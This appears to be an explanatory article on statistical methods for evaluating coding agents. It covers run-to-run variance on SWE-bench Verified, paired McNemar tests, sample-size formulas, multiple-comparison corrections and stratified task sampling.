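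### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how much coding agents vary from run to run. It tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, not to be confused with the DeepSWE suite) and Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the richer R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. Running all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations took 60,000 attempts and 25.58 billion tokens.

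The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviations were still 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six exceeded 1.5. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can still change which token ranks highest, and one different token changes the context for all the tokens after it. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change a class called Paginator in Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the class, and the other planned to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new method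 in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

A lower temperature can also change the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at 0. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chances of answering each one correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, it would always get the questions with a chance above one half right and the others wrong. This removes the run-to-run variation but triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

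Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many full runs of each version a developer needs in order to detect a true gain Δ, given a standard deviation σ between runs:

runs ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Nine runs of each of the two versions add up to 9,000 attempts, which would cost about $11,600 at the $1.29 per task that Claude Opus 5 cost on Verified.

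On a 50-task suite with the same mix of tasks, σ grows by a factor of √10, to 4.7 points. Two runs of the *same* agent would then differ by more than 13 points about one time in 20. The formula gives these requirements:

| True gain | Runs of 500 tasks | Runs of 50 tasks | Attempts per version, 500 tasks | Attempts per version, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 4 | 500 | 200 |
| 5 points | 2 | 15 | 1,000 | 750 |
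| 2 points | 9 | 89 | 4,500 | 4,450 |
| 1 point | 36 | 354 | 18,000 | 17,700 |

The smaller suite saves almost nothing when a developer wants to detect a small gain. It is cheaper only for detecting large gains, where even one full run of 500 tasks is more than the developer needs. A developer who runs 50 tasks once with each version can expect to detect a true gain of about 19 points. With five attempts per task, the detectable gain falls to about 8 points.

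These figures don't account for task-sampling error, so they hold only for the tasks that were run. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for the same omission.

The models in the experiment are also far weaker than today's best. If an agent solves 97 percent of Verified, its score across repeated runs can have a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, because the within-task variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate.

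### How much of the variance comes from repeats

The split differs a great deal between suites and agents. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) built a suite of 16 Java programming scenarios, each tested with both a neutral and an irritable simulated user. They ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to be inconsistent, five times on each of the 32 combinations. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

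Zhou and colleagues found much more consistency. They tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode exercises, five times with each of two prompts. On average, 80 percent of the exercises had the same outcome in all five runs. However, each attempt was a single answer at a low temperature of 0.3, without tools or a repository, so runs had less opportunity to diverge.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results can also be used to estimate the within-task and between-task variance. On a fixed set of 500 tasks, the within-task variance is 500 times the squared standard deviation between runs, and the between-task variance is p(1 − p) minus the within-task variance. The estimates are rough, because the true standard deviation could be about 80 percent higher than one computed from ten runs.

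| Agent or model | Tasks | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Within-task share | Most that repeats can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 0.17 | 0.06 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens | 0.07 | 0.13 | 63% | 39% |
| Median of 14 models | LeetCode | – | – | 26% | 14% |

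Even with the AgentLens figures, running more tasks is better than repeating the same ones, though by a smaller margin. Running 100 tasks once would give a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 points for running 20 tasks five times.

AgentLens also has a combined quality index, which averages the pass rate on automatic checks and five graded scores from a language model judge. It varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points over the five runs. The pass rate makes up a sixth of the index but accounted for 60.5 percent of its variance.

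An evaluator can estimate the within-task variance by running the suite twice. Two attempts at task i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the within-task variance is half the share of tasks whose outcome changes. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran several models in three scaffolds without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share that changed outcome was 13 percent, according to Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*. That implies a within-task variance of about 0.065. (Swapping the scaffold changed about as many outcomes.)

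Counting changes task by task gives a far more precise estimate than comparing the total scores of a few runs. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks with coin-flip outcomes, and the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks.

An evaluation with a single task can only measure how the agent varies on that task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, using two models and 52 runs of each combination. They scored the result by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When comparisons used three runs per combination, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to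 44 percent of the time. A team would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each to rank the agents reliably.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated attempts make it possible to report two further scores. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks. If an agent made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

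pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task solved in three of five attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 90 percent and pass^2 is 3/10 = 30 percent. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

| Agent or model | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Verified | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
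| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, Verified | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 46.9% | 72.5% | 96.9% |

The AgentLens row follows from the pass counts above: 15 of the 32 combinations passed every time and 31 passed at least once.

pass@k can replace the success rate when the user will pay for k attempts and has a reliable way to recognise a good one. On SWE-bench the hidden tests do this, but a developer with a fresh bug report has no such tests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did have a way to choose, since they could score each program on a separate set of flights. Picking the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt. So three attempts were worth paying for, even though three were far too few to rank the agents.

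pass^k suits an agent that runs unattended and has to succeed every time. It separates agents that the success rate cannot. Imagine one agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and another that solves every task with probability 60 percent. Both have a success rate of 60 percent, but their pass^5 is 60 and 8 percent, and their pass@5 is 60 and 99 percent.

Pass@k and pass^k are both averages over the tasks that the evaluator happened to draw, so neither can replace a larger sample of tasks. A high pass@5 also doesn't show that an agent is good at the first attempt. But if a leaderboard publishes both pass@1 and pass^2, anyone can use them to split the variance. The within-task variance equals pass@1 − pass^2, and the between-task variance equals pass^2 − (pass@1)².

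### Time limits, memory and servers

The variance formula treats attempts as independent draws under the same conditions. But the machines also affect the score, and repeating tasks on the same machines doesn't average that effect out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 percentage points higher under the loosest setting, which had no resource limits, than under the strictest, which enforced each task's stated resources as a hard limit. On a 50-task suite, that difference would be three tasks.

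The infrastructure error rate was 5.8 percent under the strict setting, where a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt. Allowing up to three times the stated resources removed most of these failures, and allowing more than that helped agents solve additional tasks. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points.

Time limits can do more damage to results. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of requests to the same codebase, one run of GLM-5.2 hit the time limit in 28 of its 58 attempts, and the paper excludes that run from its comparison. Time limits also affect agents unequally. *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the eight-hour limit.

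Terminal-Bench's maintainers had used Anthropic's method to set that limit. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. As a result, version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. They now treat any change to an agent's time, processor or memory allowance as a new major version, so old scores no longer count and agents have to run again.

A developer who compares two versions of an agent can apply the same rule by fixing the limits for both and counting timeouts separately from wrong answers. It also helps to alternate the two versions' attempts, because a hosted model can slow down or change during the day. If all of one version's attempts run in the morning and the other's in the afternoon, even a hundred repeats cannot show whether a difference comes from the agent or the hosted model.

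## When can two agents be told apart on the same few tasks?

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks, agent B solves 25 of the same 50, and they disagree on 11 tasks, meaning that one solves the task and the other fails. This 10-point lead is weak evidence that A is better, because two equally good agents that disagree on 11 tasks would differ by at least 10 points about 23 percent of the time. To reliably detect a true gap of 10 points, a developer typically needs about 150 shared tasks, or about 390 per agent if the two agents run on different tasks.

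### Only the disagreements matter

Here is an invented breakdown of the two scores:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| A fails | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Both agents solve 22 of the 50 tasks and both fail 17. Those 39 tasks add the same amount to each score, so the whole gap comes from the 11 discordant tasks, which one agent solves and the other fails. A solves eight of them and B solves three, so A leads by (8 − 3)/50, or 10 percentage points.

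To get the standard error, let Dᵢ be A's result on task i minus B's result. It is 1 if only A solves the task, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. The average of Dᵢ is the gap, g. Squaring turns both 1 and −1 into 1, so the average of Dᵢ² is the share of discordant tasks, d. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives

SE = √((d − g²)/n).

With d = 0.22 and g = 0.10, the standard error is 6.5 points and the normal 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −2.7 to 22.7 points.

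If the agents had run on two separate random samples of 50 tasks, the variances of their scores would add up. The standard error would be √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/50), or 9.9 points, and the interval would run from −9.4 to 29.4. Miller shows that running both agents on the same tasks subtracts twice the covariance between their results from this sum. Both agents solve 44 percent of the tasks, while independent agents with these scores would both solve 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent. The covariance is therefore 0.14, and pairing reduces the variance per task from 0.49 to 0.21.

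Two agents' separate confidence intervals are a poor guide to whether the agents differ. Suppose A solves 30 of 50 tasks, B solves 23, and their only disagreements are seven tasks that A alone solves. Their Wilson intervals, 46 to 72 percent and 33 to 60 percent, overlap widely, but equally good agents would split seven disagreements this unevenly less than 2 percent of the time. Wang points out that a single error bar per model cannot, in general, serve every comparison on a leaderboard, because the uncertainty of a gap depends on both models.

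### McNemar's test

The usual test for paired pass/fail results measures how surprising the split of the discordant tasks would be if neither agent were better. Each discordant task would then be equally likely to be solved by A or by B. This is also true if one agent is run twice, so the test allows for run-to-run variation as well as the choice of tasks.

Let m be the number of discordant tasks and c the number won by the agent that won fewer. The exact McNemar test adds up the probabilities of c or fewer heads in m tosses, and doubles the sum because either agent could have been the unlucky one:

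p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, c)] / 2ᵐ.

For the 8–3 split, p is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165)/2,048 = 0.23. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The p-value is not the probability that the agents are equally good. Someone with a flat prior, which treats every possible split between A and B as equally plausible, would conclude from 8–3 that A has a 93 percent probability of being better. That may be enough to choose A if both agents cost the same. But 93 percent is too optimistic if A and B differ only by a small prompt change, because most such changes make little difference and a flat prior ignores this.

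The exact test is conservative because its possible p-values come in large steps. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 artificial settings with 10 to 100 pairs each. The rate averaged 2.0 percent, below the 5 percent limit. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent. In their medical example, a 7–1 split has an exact p of 0.070 and a mid-p of 0.039. For the 8–3 split, mid-p is 0.15.

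Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test. Mid-p is the better default for small suites, but a developer has to choose between the two before seeing the results. A 7–1 split is significant under mid-p but not under the exact test, so a developer who chooses afterwards can pick whichever result they prefer.

The normal interval for the gap has the opposite fault. If the agents' results differ on five of 50 tasks and A solves all five, the interval runs from 1.7 to 18.3 points and excludes zero, although the exact p is 0.063. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal and bootstrap intervals fail on small paired samples, just as they do for single success rates, and recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two agents' results.

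### At least six disagreements

Winning every discordant task is weak evidence if there are few of them. If one agent wins all m, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six. An agent therefore needs a lead of at least six tasks for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. On n tasks, that is a gap of at least 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points on 48 tasks and 30 points on 20.

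A and B's scores of 30 and 25 are therefore too close for *any* split to reach significance on the exact test. (With mid-p, five disagreements in the same direction are enough, so the floor is 5/n.)

Disagreements in both directions raise the requirement:

| Discordant tasks | Least lopsided significant split | Gap on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 12 points |
| 9 | 8–1 | 14 points |
| 11 | 10–1 | 18 points |
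| 15 | 12–3 | 18 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 20 points |
| 30 | 21–9 | 24 points |

The floor also means that significant results from small suites overstate the true difference. If a new prompt truly adds 5 points, a 50-task test can detect the improvement only when the measured gain reaches 12 points by chance. A developer who reports only significant gains would overstate the prompt's benefit at least twofold.

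### How many tasks a comparison needs

The floor applies to the gap that an evaluator measures. Planning starts from the *true* gap, which the measured one may miss in either direction. As in the calculation for repeated runs, an 80 percent chance of a significant result requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting g = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85(d − g²)/g².

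If the agents disagree on 20 percent of tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.19/0.01, or about 150 tasks. A 5-point gap takes about 620, more than SWE-bench Verified contains. The last column of the next table gives the number of tasks needed when the agents are tested on separate samples and their success rates are near 50 percent.

| True gap | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | Separate samples, per agent |
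|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | – | 31 | 51 | 94 |
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 | 389 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 | 1,566 |
| 2 points | 1,955 | 3,917 | 5,880 | 9,809 |

The discordant share can't be smaller than the gap, so the first cell is empty. The normal approximation behind the formula underestimates the number of tasks needed when few disagreements are likely. For a 20-point gap with 20 percent discordant tasks, the exact test needs 39 tasks instead of 31. With more disagreements, the two calculations agree well. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, uses the exact test to show that a true 3-to-1 split becomes detectable at about 30 discordant pairs. A 10-point gap with 20 percent discordant tasks is a 3-to-1 split, and 150 tasks would contain 30 disagreements on average.

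Solving the formula for the gap instead gives the minimum detectable difference for a suite of fixed size:

g = √(7.85d/(n + 7.85)).

If the two agents' results differ on 20 percent of tasks, this gap is 16 points on 50 tasks, 11 on DeepSWE's 113 and 5.6 on Verified's 500. A test can still detect smaller gaps, but less often. It finds a true gap 70 percent of this size half the time, and one half this size 29 percent of the time.

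The discordant share is hard to guess. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about videos, stresses that the minimum detectable difference depends on which systems are compared as well as on the test set. In its data, a gain of 3.0 points was better supported than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the first pair of systems disagreed less often. For coding agents, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reference values from the official SWE-bench leaderboard. Among the top thirty submissions, neighbours in the ranking typically disagreed on 61 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 12 percent, and on 57 of the 299 tasks analysed from Lite, or 19 percent.

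Luck alone can make two versions of one agent disagree almost as often as a real difference between them would. Repeating attempts reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one cut the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Pairing saves less when the agents' results are weakly correlated. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the two sample-size formulas on 40 pairings of small language models and found that the unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Pairing reduces the number of questions by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that applies the factor 1 − ρ to one model's variance instead of the sum of both. For success rates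 of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

Clustering can undo the reduction in tasks that pairing allows. Pairing cancels the difficulty that a repository poses to both agents, but it doesn't cancel one agent's particular strength in, for example, Django. On MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style test, Kotawala found a 6.6-point gap that would take only 432 questions to detect if the questions were independent. A few subjects accounted for most of the gap, and the requirement rose to 13,621 questions once the calculation allowed for clustering by subject.

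A reader who has only two published scores must treat them as separate samples, and some authors do so even when both models ran on the same tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model before and after further training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the number of solved tasks rose from 60 to 73 of 89, and the unpaired interval for the gain is 1.8 to 26.8 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from 439 to 474 of 731, with an unpaired interval of −0.2 to 9.7 points and a p-value of 0.059. A paired test would have found this gain significant if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 320 tasks. Even unrelated models with these scores would disagree on only about 344, so the paired result would very probably have been significant.

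### Correcting for many comparisons

A 5 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable for one planned comparison. A developer who tests ten new prompts that make no difference against the old one has up to a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tests are independent). A leaderboard with 34 entries has 34 × 33/2 = 561 pairs, and if all the entries were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 percent level could flag about 28 of them.

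There are several standard corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Holm's sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit a little after each success, stopping at the first failure. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction has a weaker aim, which is that on average no more than 5 percent of the differences declared real should be false. It also sorts the p-values, and it compares the k-th smallest of M values with 0.05 × k/M. It then finds the largest k that passes and accepts that comparison and all those with smaller p-values. Here are the limits for five invented comparisons:

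| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts only the first difference, Holm the first two and Benjamini-Hochberg the first four.

Stricter significance limits require more tasks. With Bonferroni's correction for ten prompts, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 250 tasks instead of 150. For all 561 pairs of a 34-entry leaderboard, the limit falls to 0.00009, and an agent would need at least 15 disagreements, all in its favour, which is a gap of 31 points on 48 tasks. A developer can avoid most of this increase by deciding in advance which one or two comparisons matter.

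### What existing benchmarks can resolve

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied the exact McNemar test to published records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, they compared 34 runs on 48 shared tasks. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 225 of the 561 pairs of runs (40 percent) were unresolved, meaning the test could not rule out equal success rates. Even without correction, 207 pairs were unresolved, so the small number of tasks is the main cause. With Bonferroni's correction, the number of unresolved pairs rose to 351.

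The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee is only approximate here because the comparisons share runs and tasks. The tests also treat issues from the same repository as independent, which may make some differences look more certain than they are.

Srinivasan and Menzies then simulated comparisons with the disagreement patterns they had observed. On Verified Mini, a true gap had to reach 20.7 points, or about ten tasks, before an uncorrected test found it 80 percent of the time. They made the same calculations for six other benchmarks:

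| Benchmark | Runs | Tasks | Floor (6/n) | Minimum detectable difference | Unresolved pairs | Unresolved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points | 40% | 3 of 4 |
| USACO | 15 | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 22% | 0 of 4 |
| SciCode | 38 | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| CORE-Bench | 61 | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 68% | 7 of 8 |
| GAIA | 35 | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 32% | 7 of 9 |
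| TAU-bench Airline | 47 | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 80% | 6 of 6 |
| AssistantBench | 32 | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 100% | 2 of 2 |

The number of tasks only partly explains whether two agents can be told apart. The runs on AssistantBench, a web-research suite, all scored within 15.2 points of one another. That spread is below the floor, so no pair could have passed even an uncorrected test. TAU-bench Airline has two more tasks than Verified Mini but a much larger minimum detectable difference.

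The last column is for buyers deciding whether a more expensive agent is worth its price. Srinivasan and Menzies listed the runs that no cheaper run matched or beat, and tested each step from one to the next more expensive one. Over the seven benchmarks, 27 of 35 steps were unresolved. On Verified Mini, the leader cost $170.78 and solved 14.6 points more than a run costing $34.16, but even this difference was unresolved. The gap is seven tasks, and a 7–0 split would have stayed significant after the correction, so the cheaper agent must have solved at least one task that the leader failed.

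Using ten times as many tasks doesn't help if the agents are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues tested the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top thirty submissions on all 500 tasks of Verified and found no significant differences, with or without correction for multiple comparisons. The median gap between neighbours was one task. The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other didn't solve. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before Holm's correction and 41 after it. On the original 2,294-task benchmark, where the 24 submissions' scores ranged from 0.2 to 52.6 percent, 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

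Liu and colleagues also rescored the thirty submissions on just the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solved. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly. Tasks on which a pair agrees don't affect the paired test, so dropping them makes the leaderboard look more decisive without adding evidence that the agents differ.

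### Unresolved does not mean equal

A test may find no significant difference between two agents because it had too few tasks. In the example at the start, the interval for the gap includes zero, but it also includes a 20-point lead for A. Treating agents as equal whenever a test can't tell them apart also leads to contradictions, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C.

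To show that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and check that the whole 90 percent interval for the gap lies within it. (A 90 percent interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against each end of the margin.) Srinivasan and Menzies did this for Verified Mini with bootstrap intervals and a 10-point margin, and only 27 of the 561 pairs (4.8 percent) met this test. All 27 must be among the 225 unresolved pairs, since any resolved gap on 48 tasks is larger than 10 points. For the other 198 unresolved pairs, the benchmark could show neither that the agents differed nor that they were within 10 points of each other.

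Showing that two agents are equal to within a given margin is harder than showing a difference of that size. If two agents have identical scores on 50 tasks, an evaluator can confirm the 10-point margin only if the agents disagree on no more than eight tasks. If the agents are equally good and disagree on 20 percent of tasks, an evaluator needs about 170 tasks for an 80 percent chance of confirming the 10-point margin, and about 690 for a 5-point margin.

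## How should a subset of tasks be drawn?

The intervals and tests so far assume that the evaluator picked the tasks at random. For most small evaluations, a plain random draw with a seed fixed in advance is good enough. Grouping the tasks by difficulty first improves precision about as much as adding ten tasks to a sample of 50. Choosing tasks after seeing results does far more harm than skipping this grouping, because it biases the score in a way the confidence interval doesn't account for.

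### A random draw with a fixed seed

Simple random sampling gives every possible set of n tasks the same chance of being chosen, so each of the N tasks in the full benchmark is included with probability n/N. The success rate on the subset is then an unbiased estimate of the success rate on the full benchmark, meaning that the two are equal when averaged over all possible draws. This holds for any agent and requires no knowledge of the tasks.

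An evaluator can draw a random subset by sorting the task names, shuffling them once with a recorded seed and taking the first n. The names must be sorted first because the same seed gives a different subset if the list starts in a different order. The first 50 tasks of the shuffled list are a random sample, and so are the first 100, so a larger evaluation can later reuse the attempts from a smaller one. Without the shuffle, the first 50 tasks are not a random sample. In SWE-bench Verified, the first 50 in alphabetical order are 22 from Astropy and 28 from Django. Choosing the 50 cheapest tasks does not give a random sample either.

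A single random draw can still be unrepresentative. If 50 of 500 tasks are hard, a random subset of 50 contains five hard tasks on average, but the number ranges from two to nine in 95 percent of draws. The ordinary standard error already accounts for this variation, but an evaluator can remove it by fixing the number of hard tasks before drawing.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the benchmark into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Tasks in Verified can be grouped without running any agent, by repository or by human annotators' estimates of how long a developer would need for the fix.

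Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, used the annotators' time labels to choose 50 Verified tasks for testing 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code. They took 20 tasks labelled under 15 minutes (38.8 percent of Verified), 25 labelled 15 minutes to an hour (52.2 percent), 5 labelled one to four hours (8.4 percent) and none labelled more than four hours (0.6 percent). The three tasks in the last group therefore had no chance of selection. Excluding them can shift the expected score by at most 0.6 points, and merging them with the one-to-four-hour group would have avoided the exclusion.

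To estimate the full-benchmark success rate, the evaluator weights each stratum's measured rate p̂ₕ by the stratum's share of the benchmark, Wₕ = Nₕ/N:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + … + W_H p̂_H.

As Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, shows, this estimate is also unbiased, because each stratum's rate is unbiased and the weights are known. Its variance is

Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ,

where nₕ is the number of tasks drawn from stratum h. (The finite-population correction applies within each stratum and is left out here.)

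The simplest choice is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the subset as it has of the benchmark. The weighted estimate then equals the share of subset tasks solved, so it can be computed without weights. The variance becomes Σ Wₕpₕ(1 − pₕ)/n, and differences between the strata no longer contribute to it.

Here is an invented agent on a benchmark with roughly Verified's mix of difficulty:

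| Stratum | Share of benchmark | Success rate | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 85% | 0.1275 |
| Medium | 50% | 55% | 0.2475 |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 0.1600 |

The agent's overall success rate is 63.5 percent, so a simple random draw has a variance of 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232 per task. The weighted average of the last column is 0.191, which is 18 percent lower. With 50 tasks, this reduces the standard error from 6.8 to 6.2 points. A simple random sample would need 61 tasks to reach the same standard error.

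The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty lies within the strata. Knowing that a task is of medium difficulty doesn't help much in predicting whether this agent will solve it. Junker's examples with coloured balls show how much the strata must differ for stratifying to help. When 10, 50 and 90 percent of the balls in three urns were yellow, stratifying cut the variance by 38 percent, but with 10, 20 and 30 percent it made almost no difference.

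Stratifying by repository probably reduces variance less than stratifying by difficulty. If an agent solves 70 percent of Verified's Django tasks and 50 percent of the others, splitting the benchmark into Django and the rest reduces the variance by only 4 percent. Combining all 12 repositories with all four difficulty levels would give up to 48 strata, too many for 50 tasks. Junker cites experiments by the statistician William Cochran in which two to six strata worked well and more added little. One way to get six is to group the tasks into Django, SymPy with Sphinx, and all other projects, then split each group into fixes that take under and over 15 minutes.

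There is some direct evidence for coding agents. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compared several ways of drawing a subset, and stratifying by difficulty beat random draws on every dataset. (An even better method required records of past runs.)

If a suite has no suitable labels, an evaluator can create them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) used a small language model to sort the 200 public tasks of Terminal-Bench Pro into eight categories, such as debugging, security and machine learning, and then drew 50 tasks in proportion to category size. Mislabelled tasks reduce precision somewhat but do not cause bias, as long as the draw within each category is random.

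An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for a proportional stratified sample as if it were a simple random sample. Suppose the agent solves 17 of 20 easy tasks, 14 of 25 medium ones and 1 of 5 hard ones, for a total of 32 out of 50. The Wilson interval is 50–76 percent. Using the stratified variance narrows this only slightly, to 51–75 percent.

### Spending more on uncertain strata

Proportional allocation is not the most precise design. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that, for a fixed total of n tasks, the variance is smallest when

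nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NᵢSᵢ,

where Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) for pass/fail results. Large strata get more tasks, and so do strata where the outcome is hard to predict.

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) solves this by starting with one task per stratum and adding the others one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the variance most. If a stratum already has m tasks, one more reduces the variance of the estimated number of solved tasks by Nₕ²Sₕ²/(m(m + 1)). Starting with two tasks per stratum instead of one makes it possible to estimate the variance from the sample.

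If some tasks cost more to run than others, the same money can buy more precision. The lecture notes *Optimum Allocation* (2025) give the rule for a fixed budget, which is to make nₕ proportional to NₕSₕ/√cₕ, where cₕ is the cost of one task in the stratum. A stratum whose tasks cost four times as much gets half as many of them. Suppose that an attempt costs $1 on an easy task, $2 on a medium one and $6 on a hard one:

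| Design | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total tasks | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 20 on average | 25 on average | 5 on average | 50 | $100 on average | 6.8 points |
| Proportional | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | $100 | 6.2 |
| Neyman | 16 | 29 | 5 | 50 | $104 | 6.1 |
| Neyman with costs | 24 | 29 | 3 | 56 | $100 | 5.9 |

Neyman allocation gains almost nothing over proportional allocation here because Sₕ, the standard deviation within a stratum, hardly varies. It is 0.5 at a success rate of 50 percent and 0.4 at 20 or 80 percent. The gain is larger for an agent that solves most tasks. If an agent solves 99, 95 and 70 percent of the tasks in the three strata, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 22 percent compared with proportional allocation, because it moves about half of the easy stratum's share of the sample to the other two strata.

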